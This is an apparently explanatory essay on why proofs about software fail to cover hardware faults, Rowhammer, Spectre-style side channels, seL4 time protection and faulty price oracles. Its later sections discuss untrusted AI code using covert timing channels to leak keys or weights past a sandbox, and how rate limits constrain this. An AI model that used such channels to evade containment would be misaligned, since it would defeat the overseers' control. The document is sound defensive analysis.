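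A design error can also destroy isolation between programs. In 2024 researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, ran the same instruction sequences on several RISC-V processors and compared the results. On the C910, made by the Chinese company T-Head, some instructions wrote directly to physical memory, bypassing the hardware that keeps programs apart. Any program could therefore change any other program's data, and even a kernel with a perfect isolation proof would not have prevented it. The only known fix for the flaw, which the researchers named GhostWrite, was to switch off a whole group of instructions.

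Design errors can stay hidden for years. Sinkclose, another flaw that became public in 2024, affects AMD processors dating back to 2006. It lets an attacker who already controls the operating system's kernel install malicious software that is almost impossible to remove.

A proof that the circuit refines the instruction set can rule out such errors. It extends the chain from specification to machine code down to the circuit. But the proof covers only the design, and a chip with a manufacturing defect does not match the design.

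### Two votes out of three

Aircraft and other critical systems often have three computers do the same calculation and accept the majority answer. Suppose each is wrong with probability p, and the failures are independent. The vote can fail only if at least two are wrong. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

With p = 10^-6, this is 3 × 10^-12, more than 300,000 times smaller. Over a million steps, the (1 − ε)^n bound on the probability of staying within the specification rises from 37% to 99.9997%.

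Now suppose that a share β of each computer's failures comes from a cause that affects all three at once. The probability becomes roughly

βp + 3(1 − β)²p²

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that the vote fails | Improvement over one computer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^-12 | 333,000 times |
| One in a million | 4 × 10^-12 | 250,000 times |
| One in a thousand | 1 × 10^-9 | 1,000 times |
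| One in ten | 1 × 10^-7 | 10 times |
| All | 1 × 10^-6 | None |

The shared cause dominates once β exceeds 3p, which here is three in a million. Nobody could confirm by testing that β is so small, because engineers would have to observe hundreds of thousands of failures to see one shared failure at that rate.

Redundant computations can fail for the same reason. Three Pentiums would have returned the same wrong quotient. Three computers on one power supply can fail together, and so can three chips from the same bad batch. Running a program three times on Facebook's faulty core would have given 0 three times. Using processors from different manufacturers removes some of these causes, but an attacker who can make one machine fail at a chosen moment may be able to do the same to the others.

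Two faulty computers calculating a number will often give different wrong answers, so the system can detect that no two computers agree and stop. But a proof checker only answers yes or no, so two computers that both get it wrong will give the same answer.

Triple redundancy also takes a lot of energy, time and chip area, as Mitra and colleagues point out. Meta describes a method for AI training that uses fewer resources, in which spare machines repeat steps chosen at random. If they repeated one step in a hundred, they would have only a 1% chance of catching a single wrong step, but a 50% chance of catching a faulty machine by the time it had got 69 steps wrong.

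### Error-correcting memory

Memory can protect itself much more cheaply than by keeping three copies. The principle is to store extra bits so that valid patterns differ from each other in several places. In a toy version, the memory stores 0 as 0000 and 1 as 1111:

| Flipped bits | Memory reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Corrects it to 0000 |
| Two | 0011 | Reports an error, because both valid patterns are equally close |
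| Three | 0111 | "Corrects" it to 1111, which is wrong |

Real codes protect many bits together and need far less space. On the Nvidia workstation GPUs discussed below, error correction takes up 6.25% of the memory. It likewise corrects one flipped bit in a block, detects two, and may turn three into a wrong value without warning.

If bit flips are rare and random, three in one block almost never happen. But error correction protects only data in memory. If a faulty circuit computes 2 + 2 as 5, the memory will store the 5. Zheng and colleagues found no relation between the GPUs' wrong calculations and the number of memory errors logged.

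### Rowhammer

Main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to rewrite every row of cells regularly. In DDR5, the current standard, it does this about every 32 milliseconds. To read one bit, the chip opens the whole row by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. Each time the voltage rises and falls, the cells in neighbouring rows lose a little extra charge. If a program opens the same row many thousands of times before the next rewrite, a neighbouring cell may lose so much charge that its bit reads as the opposite value, and the rewrite then stores that wrong value.

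This effect is called Rowhammer. It is so damaging to a proof because the program does nothing forbidden. It reads only its own memory, and each read would pass WebAssembly's address check or satisfy seL4's access rules. The bit that flips may belong to another program or to a page table, which records the physical memory that each program can use. A flipped bit in a page table may give the attacker access to the whole machine.

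Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, review how many times memory rows must be opened to flip a bit. The number fell from about 140,000 in 2014 to 4,800 in 2020, although the later figure is for an attack from both sides of a row. For recent DDR5 chips, it is between 5,000 and 12,000. An attacker can open rows in one section of a chip up to 620,000 times between rewrites.

To defend against Rowhammer, most DDR5 chips count how often programs open certain memory rows, and rewrite the neighbours of the busiest ones early. The chips can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers open decoy rows to evade this defence. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) caused bit flips in all 15 DDR5 devices they tested, all from one manufacturer, SK Hynix, and took full control of an ordinary desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds. According to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer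 Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, tripling the rewrite rate stops the attack but slows the computer by 8.4%.

A more thorough defence counts how many times each row is opened. The DDR5 standard has included this since April 2024, but Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, written after the Phoenix attack, states that DDR5 systems at the time did not yet support it. Taneja and Qureshi expect companies to reuse today's vulnerable modules in new servers, perhaps for more than a decade.

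Microsoft has therefore built a defence called Sigries into the processor of its Azure Cobalt 200 servers, rather than the memory chips. Sigries normally counts how often the busiest rows are opened. If too many rows are busy, it switches to rewriting the neighbours of randomly chosen ones. Taneja and Qureshi argue that the two methods are safe separately but not together. Each method assumes that a row starts with a count of zero, but a row can have hundreds of openings left over when Sigries switches back.

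With their assumed settings, a row can tolerate 3,000 openings and the counting method allows up to 2,998, so the leftover openings push the total over the limit. They calculate that an attacker who moved between sections of the memory could cause a failure in about a second, compared with 13 years for random rewriting alone. These figures are estimates because Microsoft has not published its settings, but the logical mistake does not depend on them. In the terms used for the transfer program, each method preserves an invariant that the other fails to establish.

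**Graphics memory.** Researchers first produced Rowhammer flips in a GPU's memory in 2025. *GPUHammer* describes up to eight flips across four sections of the memory of an Nvidia A6000. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction. This was sensible at the time, because with eight random flips in that much memory, the chance that any two share a 16-byte block is about one in a million.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then found a way to cause thousands of times as many bit flips. On an Nvidia A5000 with error correction off, four sections of memory had about 94,000 flips. If these had been scattered at random, about 266 blocks would have contained two. Lin and colleagues counted 306, along with two blocks that contained three. The attackers hardly needed to target particular blocks to get two flips in one, because the number of such pairs grows with the square of the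 number of flips.

They also attacked an A6000 with error correction on. It had about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which disabled the GPU until someone reset it. They could also take over the host computer. One method used a triple bit flip that the memory miscorrected. Another used double flips, which the GPU detected but did not act on for about ten milliseconds.

The attack did not work on the other memory types Lin and colleagues tested, including HBM, which most large AI accelerators use. For the affected cards, Nvidia recommends keeping error correction on, restricting untrusted programs, and watching for unusual numbers of memory errors. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that a complete fix requires new hardware.

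One access pattern caused eight bit flips on one card, but a more effective pattern caused more than 50,000 on the same model of card.

### The circuit that used the rest of the chip

An optimiser can also exploit physical effects even when nobody intends an attack. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. He used a chip that software can rewire and limited the circuit to 100 of the chip's cells. A program loaded 50 random designs onto the real chip in turn and scored how well each separated the tones. It then combined and altered the best designs to make the next generation.

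After a few thousand generations, the circuit worked almost perfectly, although it had no clock. Its cells reacted within billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone took a thousandth of a second. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. These cells probably influenced the others through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The design also worked less well in another part of the same chip, and it tolerated only a limited range of temperatures.

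In a digital model of the chip, a cell with no path to the output cannot affect the output. Thompson's program used no such model. It tested designs on the real chip and kept those that scored well, whether they relied on logic or physical quirks. It could not have found these effects if it had scored the designs in a digital simulator.

An AI that searches for plans or programs only inside an exact software model cannot discover hardware quirks that the model leaves out, though its output may still trigger one by accident. An AI that learns by trying things on a real machine and measuring the results may come to rely on those quirks, in which case a proof based on the instruction set will not cover what it does.

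### Proving the chip from physics

Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author on *Provably safe systems*, wants to extend the proofs down to the physics. Engineers already describe a chip in layers, with digital logic on top of a physical layout, and electrodynamics and the physics of materials below that. Each layer justifies the one above. Omohundro considers Rowhammer an example of what happens when an attacker can reach below the digital layer, and proposes two remedies:

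- **For new chips:** prove that the physical design really behaves as the digital model says.
- **For existing memory:** build a formal model of its electrodynamics and use it to describe every dangerous pattern of access. AI would then rewrite programs, with proofs that the new versions never produce such a pattern.

Critics object that nobody can simulate physical systems precisely enough. Omohundro replies that a proof needs only a bound on what a system can do. Take a weight of mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k, with position x and speed v. Its motion follows m·x″ = −k·x, and its energy is

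E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The energy changes at the rate v(m·x″ + k·x), which is zero, so E stays constant. The weight can therefore never be further than √(2E/k) from the centre, and we can show this without calculating its position at any particular time.

A much simplified bound for memory would look similar. Suppose a cell starts with charge Q and needs at least Q_min to read correctly. It loses at most L by ordinary leakage before the next rewrite, and at most d each time a neighbouring row opens. After n openings, the bit is safe if

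Q − L − nd ≥ Q_min

L and d are hard to find because they have to hold for the weakest of billions of cells, at every permitted temperature, after years of wear. Physicists may know the fundamental laws, as Omohundro argues, but they cannot work out from those laws how a factory made a particular cell. A proof about the design would not cover the 5,000 chips per million that leave the factory with defects. If engineers choose very cautious values, the formula may allow so few openings that the memory is too slow to use.

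The formula could also omit an effect. It counts how many times a row is opened, but researchers later discovered RowPress, in which keeping a row open for a long time also disturbs its neighbours. A proof based on the count alone would have been logically valid but wrong about the chip. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance*, a 2026 paper on both effects, addresses the remaining gap between physical models and measurements.

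A tool that rewrites existing programs could not identify which accesses are dangerous, because manufacturers do not disclose which rows are next to each other inside a chip. Two programs that each stay below the limit could also exceed it together. And rewriting protects a computer only if the computer refuses to run any program without a proof, because an attacker could otherwise run code that has not been rewritten.

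Counting how often each row is opened requires much less physics. Measurements only have to establish how many openings the weakest row can tolerate, and a digital circuit then keeps every row below that number. Engineers can prove such a circuit correct with the methods they already use for arithmetic circuits. They can also leave a margin for measurement error. If tests suggest that rows tolerate 5,000 openings and the circuit acts at 2,000, the protection still works even if the true limit is well below 5,000. RowPress needs a separate limit on how long a row may stay open, which a digital circuit can also enforce.

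## Side channels: effects the model leaves out

A processor can follow its instruction set perfectly, with no bad cores or flipped bits, and still reveal a secret to someone who has no permission to read it. Suppose a server holds a secret 16-byte token and accepts a request only if the request contains the same token. This is the obvious way to compare the two:

```
for i = 0 to 15 {
    if guess[i] != secret[i] { return false }
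}
return true
```

The specification requires the function to return true exactly when all 16 bytes are equal. The function meets this specification, and the proof is short. An attacker who sees only the answers may need 2^128 guesses, or about 3 × 10^38.

But the function stops at the first wrong byte, so it runs slightly longer when the first byte is right. An attacker who can measure the difference tries all 256 values of the first byte, keeps the slowest, and moves on to the second byte. The worst case is now 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

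Random noise in the measurements provides only limited protection. Averaging n measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so if the noise is 100 times as large as the difference, the attacker needs roughly 10,000 measurements of each guess. At 1,000 requests a second, measuring all the guesses takes about 11 hours.

The usual repair is to read every byte whatever the earlier ones were:

```
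d := 0
for i = 0 to 15 {
    d := d | (guess[i] ^ secret[i])
}
return d == 0
```

Here `^` gives 0 only if two bytes are equal, and `|` keeps any 1 bit that has appeared, so d ends at 0 only if every pair matches. Both versions satisfy the same specification. If an AI agent told to speed up the server swapped the fast version back in, a verifier would correctly report that the two were equivalent.

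### Observation functions

Noninterference, the property that changing secrets never changes what an observer sees, depends on an *observation function*. This function maps each state of the system to the part that the observer can see. If O(s) is the sequence of observations in a run that starts from state s, the property is

if s and t differ only in their secrets, then O(s) = O(t)

Let O give the server's answers, and let O′ give the answers and the number of steps. Suppose two possible tokens both differ from the guess, but only one of them starts with the same byte as the guess. The fast version answers false for both tokens, so the two runs look the same under O, but it takes more steps on the token with the matching first byte, so the runs differ under O′.

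A proof for O′ also holds for O, since anyone who sees O′ can work out O, but a proof for O may not hold for O′. A real observer may see more than either function includes, such as the time in nanoseconds, the state of the processor's caches, or the machine's power use and heat.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) leaves out power, heat, sound and radio emissions because measuring them generally requires being near the machine. But the Hertzbleed attack of 2022 exploited differences in power remotely. Processors adjust their speed to the power they draw, so a difference in power becomes a difference in time, which someone far away can measure.

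### Caches

Reading from main memory can take hundreds of processor cycles, so processors keep copies of recently used data in *caches*, small memories that respond in a few cycles. The instruction set does not include caches because they affect only how long a read takes, not the value it returns.

Suppose programs A and B take turns on one core. A fills the cache with its own data and pauses. B then runs, and its data pushes some of A's out. When A resumes and times its own reads, the slow ones show which parts of the cache B used. If B used a secret number as an address, these timings reveal something about that number, even though A never touches B's memory and every read obeys the kernel's access rules.

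Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives five small programs whose running time may reveal a secret:

| What the program does | When its running time reveals the secret |
|---|---|
| Waits 1 second or 100 seconds, depending on the secret | On any processor |
| Multiplies an input by the secret | If multiplication is faster for some numbers, such as 0 |
| Returns one of two constants, depending on the secret | On most processors, because jumps affect timing |
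| Reads memory at a secret address, then at an address the attacker chose | If the processor has a data cache |
| Checks that an index lies inside an array before using it | If the processor runs ahead before it knows the result of the check |

The program in the top row would leak on any processor design. The others may be safe on one chip and leak on another, and programmers can't tell from the instruction set which chips are safe.

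### Speculative execution and Spectre

The program in the bottom row is the most surprising, because its author never meant it to handle secrets at all. It looks roughly like this:

```
if i < size {
    y := table[i]
    z := other[64 * y]
}
```

The value of `size` may have to come from main memory. The processor predicts from past runs whether the test will succeed, and carries on without waiting for the value. This is called *speculative execution*. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and restores its registers. But it does not restore the cache, as *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences, explains.

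Suppose i lies beyond the end of the table and the processor wrongly predicts that the test will succeed. It reads a byte y that the program should never read, then loads a part of `other` that depends on y. When the test fails, the processor undoes both steps, but the loaded part of `other` stays in the cache. An attacker can work out which part was loaded by timing memory accesses, and so learn y.

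*Spectre Attacks* (2018) introduced this family of attacks. It demonstrates one attack that reads the whole memory of a test program and another that uses ordinary JavaScript to break out of a browser's sandbox.

Theorems about programs remain true despite Spectre. In a semantics based on the instruction set, a program whose index fails the test skips the block, so the forbidden read never happens. WebAssembly's address check still works in this sense. The mistake was to conclude that nobody can learn data by running a program that never reads it. Justifying that conclusion requires a model of the *microarchitecture*, the internal design that the instruction set leaves to the manufacturer.

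An attacker can exploit the microarchitecture just by running code, so such attacks fall within "pure cyber". ARIA lists microarchitectural side channels among the ways to attack a system below its verified layer.

### Leaks between virtual machines

After Spectre, processor manufacturers tried to stop a virtual machine from influencing the processor's predictions for the hypervisor. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich found that this separation was incomplete, according to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*. Their attack, VMScape, lets code in a virtual machine read memory from the part of the hypervisor that runs as an ordinary program.

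SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the VMScape attack works on all of AMD's Zen processors and some older Intel ones. According to Kaspersky, it read 32 bytes a second from a machine with default settings, almost without errors. OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that the researchers extracted disk encryption keys in about 18 minutes. Many such keys are only 32 bytes long, so the researchers presumably spent most of that time finding them.

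Linux now makes the processor clear its stored predictions before returning to that part of the hypervisor. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports a typical slowdown of about 1%. The hypervisor, KVM with QEMU, has no formal proof, but even a confidentiality proof would not have ruled out the attack if it modelled only registers and memory.

Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, consider it infeasible to stop timing attacks by denying untrusted code a clock, except in very restricted systems. A program can also use a clock on another machine. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) concerns leaks in the cloud that attackers measure this way.

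### Constant-time code

*Constant-time* programming, the standard discipline for cryptographic software, has three rules:

- Never branch on a secret.
- Never use a secret as part of a memory address.
- Never give a secret to an instruction whose running time depends on its inputs.

Despite its name, constant-time code may still vary in running time with public data. To check a program, researchers extend the model to record every branch, every address and every input to a variable-time instruction. They then prove that this record does not depend on secrets. The tool ct-verif does this by combining two copies of the program, which get the same public inputs but different secrets, and using a solver to look for a difference between their records.

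Constant-time code slows a program more when the program could otherwise have skipped more work. For a random guess, the fast comparison usually stops after one byte, while the constant-time version always reads 16. This slowdown hardly matters for a token, but it matters more when a secret determines which data to use. To add up a secret selection of 1,000 records out of a million, constant-time code has to read all one million and multiply each by 0 or 1. *MammothDP* (2026), a system for training decision trees on private data, uses bit masks for a sum of this kind.

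Several problems remain even if the code obeys all three rules:

- **The processor may be less regular than the model.** Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, point out that HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, assumes that multiplication always takes the same time. On some Arm and older Intel-compatible chips it does not.
- **The compiler may add a branch.** Researchers have proved that certain compilers keep constant-time code constant-time. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) extends such proofs to programs with nondeterminism.
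- **The processor may speculate.** A program that never branches on a secret can still leak it along a path that the processor took by mistake.

*Speculative constant-time* adds these mistaken paths to the model and requires that they also leak nothing. *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (2025) describes a way to rewrite a program so that an ordinary constant-time checker can check this property. The rewriting is sound and complete, so the new program is constant-time exactly when the original is speculative constant-time. Several implementations of post-quantum cryptography already follow the stricter rule, though experts find such code even harder to write.

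Processors can also restrict speculation themselves, for example by delaying certain reads. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020) compares several such defences. They make a sandbox safe if its code has the usual bounds checks, because the sandbox only has to keep outside data from getting in. Constant-time cryptographic code already has the secret in its registers, so it also needs further checks or instructions that block speculation.

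### Contracts between hardware and software

Programmers can't follow the third rule without knowing which instructions vary in time. A *leakage contract* adds this information to the instruction set by listing what each instruction may reveal. If C(s) is the sequence of things the contract allows a run from state s to reveal, and A(s) is what an attacker sees in each clock cycle, there are two properties to prove:

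- **Hardware:** if C(s) = C(t), then A(s) = A(t).
- **Program:** if s and t differ only in their secrets, then C(s) = C(t).

Together, the two properties imply that if s and t differ only in their secrets, then A(s) = A(t), provided the caches and other hidden parts of the processor start in the same state in both runs. The chip's designers prove the hardware property, and programmers can prove the software property without knowing anything about caches.

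Reineke illustrates this with a simple processor on which division takes 32 cycles, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract that lists only the number being divided is wrong for this chip, because dividing the same number by 0 and by 42 takes different times. A contract that lists the divisor is correct but, like any sound abstraction, rejects some harmless programs, because the timing reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1.

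Any slowdown from a contract comes from following it. Software has to avoid the leaks the contract lists, and hardware may have to give up optimisations that would add new ones.

Lau and colleagues have taken this approach furthest. They gave a machine-checked proof that the timing of a processor with branch prediction and interrupts depends only on what its contract lists. They then combined this result with a verified checker for constant-time code and applied both to a program for the Salsa20 cipher, which produced a single theorem about the program running on the circuit. The contract is an intermediate step in the proof, so nobody has to trust that it is right. The theorem also rules out undiscovered timing leaks, because it covers everything the attacker can observe from cycle to cycle.

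Lau and colleagues also had to stop the processor from using secrets to settle choices that the specification leaves open, such as exactly when to respond to an interrupt. They keep these choices open but require that a fixed function of public information determine them. The designer can pick any such function, and none can leak a secret.

The processor has a minimal instruction set, runs one thread and cannot modify its own program. The theorem does not cover power use or timing differences within a single clock cycle. Earlier proofs cover other simple open-source processors, but Reineke reports that current methods cannot handle complex commercial ones, whose designs are also secret. Arm and Intel now offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, but these do not rule out timing differences caused by speculative execution.

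Outsiders can only test such chips. They run a program on two inputs that the contract treats as equivalent and look for any difference. The tool Revizor finds Spectre this way, and later work with the method found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies similar tests to open designs before manufacture.

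### Time protection in seL4

An operating system cannot rely on every program to be constant-time. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Klein, 2019) points out that seL4's confidentiality proofs don't address this problem because they don't model time. Ge and colleagues therefore proposed *time protection*, in which the kernel prevents one domain from affecting another's timing. The kernel must either divide each shared part of the hardware between the domains or reset it when switching between them.

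The kernel can divide the larger caches by *colouring*. The hardware can store a given page of memory only in one part of the cache, which determines the page's colour, so the kernel gives each domain pages of different colours. The number of colours is

cache size ÷ (ways × page size)

where "ways" is the number of places in the cache that can hold a given block. A one-megabyte cache with 16 ways and pages of four kilobytes has 16 colours. A core's smallest cache, with 32 kilobytes and eight ways, has only one, so the kernel cannot divide it and has to empty it at every switch. Emptying takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, which would itself be a signal, so the kernel always waits until a fixed time before it starts the next program. Each domain also gets its own copy of the kernel, whose code leaves traces in the cache too.

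Engineers measure a leak by its *channel capacity*, the most information that a receiver can gain on average from each signal. A receiver who can always tell two equally likely signals apart gains one bit. One who is right 60% of the time gains 0.029 bits, or 29 millibits, and one who is right 51% of the time gains 0.3 millibits. Ge and colleagues estimated the information per signal for equally likely signals:

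| Source of the leak | Without protection (millibits) | With protection (millibits) |
|---|---|---|
| A core's data cache, Intel | 4,000 | 0.6 |
| The kernel's own code, Intel | 790 | 0.6 |
| Second-level cache, Intel | 2,700 | 50.5 |
| Time taken to empty the caches, Arm | 1,400 | 16.3 |

With protection on, the leakage measured for the data cache and for emptying the caches was within measurement noise. The second-level cache still leaked, probably because Intel's chip loads data before programs request it and the kernel cannot reset the circuit responsible.

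Without protection, the leak through the kernel's code carried 395 bits a second. With protection, 0.6 millibits per signal remained, which Ge and colleagues treat as negligible. If that remainder is a real leak, it would carry 0.3 bits a second at 500 signals a second, enough to send a 128-bit key in about seven minutes.

The protection had little effect on speed. Four test programs that shared a core with an attacking program ran between 5.5% slower and 5.8% faster than without it. Some ran faster because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache. But the connection to memory also carries signals, so stopping deliberate signalling requires all cores to work for the same domain at any one time. On a 64-core server, a program that uses one core would leave the other 63 idle.

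Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that Intel and Arm processors lacked some of the necessary reset instructions. Researchers added one such instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor. It occupies 0.4% of the chip's area and takes no longer than emptying the data cache. Buckley and colleagues used it with separate kernel copies to reduce the leak through the kernel's code on that processor from 9.6 millibits to 0.1, which is indistinguishable from noise.

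They also proved a theorem about time protection. Manufacturers don't specify the exact order of memory accesses, so the model keeps a set of all the addresses that a domain *might* touch, and the proof covers every possible sequence of accesses to them. If the set stays within the domain's own share of memory and the hardware resets everything else, the next domain's timing does not depend on what the previous one did. Nondeterminism is safe in this confidentiality proof because every possible sequence looks the same to the observer.

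Preparing the proof exposed a weakness in the earlier design. Ge and colleagues had tried to put the kernel's remaining shared data into a known cache state by reading all of it. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no series of ordinary reads can do this reliably unless the designer knows the cache's rule for discarding data.

The theorem does not yet apply to seL4's code. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) reports that the original plan left more than 685 existing proofs broken, even after the team had repaired others. The team has switched to a fixed set of addresses. The new proofs are still in progress and cover one core and domains that never communicate.

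Communication between domains is hard to restrict to one direction. If one domain writes to shared memory and another only reads it, the reads still change the cache, and the writer can detect the change. Copying the data between separate areas avoids the problem but adds 19–34% overhead per page. Sison's group is now building a faster method on a RISC-V processor that lets the kernel divide its largest cache flexibly.

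### When the code inside is the sender

The leaks discussed so far have mostly been unintentional, as the term "side channel" usually implies. A *covert channel* has a sender that cooperates with the receiver, and code from an untrusted AI could be such a sender. Constant-time programming doesn't prevent this because it only works if the program's author follows its rules, so the kernel or the host has to enforce the protection.

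Suppose code in a sandbox may answer each question only with yes or no, so each answer carries one bit. If the code can also choose which millisecond of a one-second window to answer in, it has 1,000 choices and can send almost ten more bits. The host can prevent this by releasing every answer at the end of the second. It also has to send a default answer if the code is late, because otherwise lateness would be a signal.

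The same precaution achieves little for a sandbox that sends 1,000-byte replies, since the text of each reply can already carry 8,000 bits. Ge and colleagues accept this for cloud servers. Virtual machines there can communicate with the outside world anyway, so only side channels are worth closing. Covert channels matter when the permitted channel is very narrow, or when a safety argument depends on two programs being unable to communicate, as when one AI checks another's work.

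### Limiting the rate

To close a channel completely, one has to show that the observer sees exactly the same thing whatever the secret is. One forgotten prediction circuit is enough to make that false. A limit on the rate is easier to prove, because it only requires counting. If an observer can distinguish at most N outcomes per message, each message reveals at most

log₂ N bits

Suppose the host releases one fixed message every ten seconds, in one of four time slots. The timing can carry at most two bits per message, or 0.2 bits a second, whether the sender influences it through a cache, heat or a simple delay. The proof only has to cover the short program that releases the messages.

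How much protection this gives depends on the size of the secret:

| Secret | At 0.2 bits a second | At VMScape's 32 bytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| A 128-bit key | 11 minutes | Half a second |
| An AI model of one terabyte | 1.3 million years | 1,000 years |

A slow channel is therefore a serious threat to passwords and keys but little threat to a large model's weights. A company can keep keys out of the sandbox or replace them before the channel could leak them.

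The limit applies only to observers who see just the released messages. A program on the same machine may have a faster channel through the caches, and someone with a power meter may have another. The rates also add up, so 1,000 sandboxes at 0.2 bits a second each could together send 200 bits a second.

A limit can also be statistical. *MammothDP*'s code is constant-time in its branches and memory accesses, but its total running time can still vary with the data. *MammothDP* proves a bound on this variation based on *differential privacy*. Roughly, changing one person's data changes the probability of any given running time by at most a stated factor. Such bounds weaken with repeated runs. If the factor is 1.1 for one run, it can reach 1.1^10, or about 2.6, after ten.

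## Where software acts on the physical world and on people

Many programs depend on facts about things outside the computer. A thermostat program turns the heating on when a sensor reads below 18 degrees. A proof can show that it does this for every possible reading. But if someone has put the sensor next to a radiator, the room may be at 12 degrees while the program correctly leaves the heating off.

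Let v be the true value and r the reading. An exact model of the program supports proofs of the form

for every r, the program's action is right for r

The owner wants the action to be right for the true value v, which is guaranteed only if the reading r is equal or close enough to v. Cryptographic signatures help against forgery by letting the program check which sensor sent a reading and that nobody altered it on the way. But they don't ensure that the reading is accurate, since a sensor next to a radiator still produces a valid signature on the wrong temperature.

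### The price of collateral

*Smart contracts* are programs that run on a blockchain, where many computers execute the same code under the same published rules. A contract can look up account balances because they are part of the blockchain's state. Market prices come from outside the blockchain, so the contract needs a price feed, or *oracle*.

Aave is a lending service built from smart contracts. A borrower deposits one digital currency as collateral and borrows another. The loan's *health factor* is roughly

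(value of the collateral × the share that Aave counts) ÷ debt

If it falls below 1, anyone may repay the debt and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus. This is called *liquidation*, and it protects the lenders when collateral loses value.

*Formal Verification of Aave's protocol-V2* (2020) describes how the verification company Certora proved many properties of Aave's second version, including that a transfer changes both accounts by the right amount. The work also exposed serious bugs, including one that increased a user's debt when the user repaid part of it. Certora had not yet specified the rule that no action by a borrower can take their health factor from above 1 to below 1. Even a proof of that rule would have relied on whatever price the contract received.

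On 10 March 2026, a wrong price in Aave's third version led to about $26 million of liquidations. The collateral was wstETH, a token that earns income, so that its exchange rate against another token, stETH, slowly rises. A sudden jump in the rate could mean that someone is manipulating it, so Aave limits the rate with a cap:

cap = reference rate + allowed growth since the reference date

*Post-Mortem*, a report on Aave's forum, explains how the cap came out too low:

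1. The reference rate stored in the contract was 1.1572.
2. An automated system calculated that it should be 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier.
3. The contract lets the reference rate rise by at most 3% every three days, so it rose only to 1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919.
4. The reference date had no such limit, so it moved to seven days earlier as planned.
5. The contract added a week's growth to 1.1919 and arrived at a cap of 1.1939, although the real rate was about 1.229.

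Aave therefore valued wstETH about 2.85% too low. A loan with a health factor of 1.02 fell to 0.99, so anyone could liquidate it even though its collateral had lost no value. Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts.

The accounts lost a combined total of about 499 ETH (Ethereum's own currency), or roughly $1 million. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) puts the loss at $26 million, but that was the value of the collateral, and the liquidators repaid the borrowers' debts in return. About 380 ETH of the loss came directly from the wrong rate (10,938 × (1.229 − 1.194)), and the rest was bonuses and fees. Aave recovered part of the money and planned to pay the borrowers the remainder from its treasury.

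The contracts ran as written all day, so a proof that Aave liquidates only loans whose health factor is below 1 *at the reported price* would have remained valid.

The agent could have prevented this particular loss with a simple check of the new cap against the current rate. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a separate review by another of Aave's advisers, notes that this was the first update from a newly installed agent, and that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the fault. Chaos Labs, which ran the agent, accepted responsibility in its own *Post-Mortem* comments and promised to add a check of the cap against the current rate before future updates.

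The contract cannot ignore every cap below the current rate because, as Chaos Labs points out, the cap exists to override a rate that someone has pushed up. If the cap is 1.194 and the rate is 1.229, either the cap is wrong or someone has manipulated the rate. The contract contains the same two numbers in both cases, so telling them apart requires information from outside the contract.

If engineers can bound a feed's error, a proof can allow for it, but lenders then have less protection. Suppose the reported health factor is always within 3% of the true one. To never liquidate a healthy loan, Aave would have to wait until the reported figure fell below 0.97. If that figure was 3% too high, the true one would already be 0.97 ÷ 1.03, or about 0.94. The 3% bound is itself an assumption. Using the median of several feeds makes it more plausible, unless they all copy the same exchange.

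### The Perseverance landing

A proof can show that a program sends the right command, but not that the equipment will carry it out or that the result will be what the owner wanted.

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, in a crater with boulders, ditches and cliffs. In the last part of the descent, a navigation system compared camera pictures with stored images of the terrain so that the lander could correct its course. In *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars*, Hupcey and Campbell describe how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked the design of the chip that processed the pictures.

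Different parts of the chip ran on different clocks. If one part samples a signal at the moment another part is changing it, the sampled value may settle unpredictably as 0 or 1. The engineers used a verification tool to find the places where this could happen and added circuits to synchronise the signals. They also used a tool called PropCheck, which searches all the states a design can reach for violations of stated properties. Ordinary simulation covers only some of those states. (Campbell works for Siemens, which sells the tools.)

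The article's title overstates what these checks could show. They covered only the design of one chip, not the parachute, the rockets or the accuracy of the stored images. If dust had hidden the landmarks, the lander could have come down on a boulder even though the chip processed every picture correctly.

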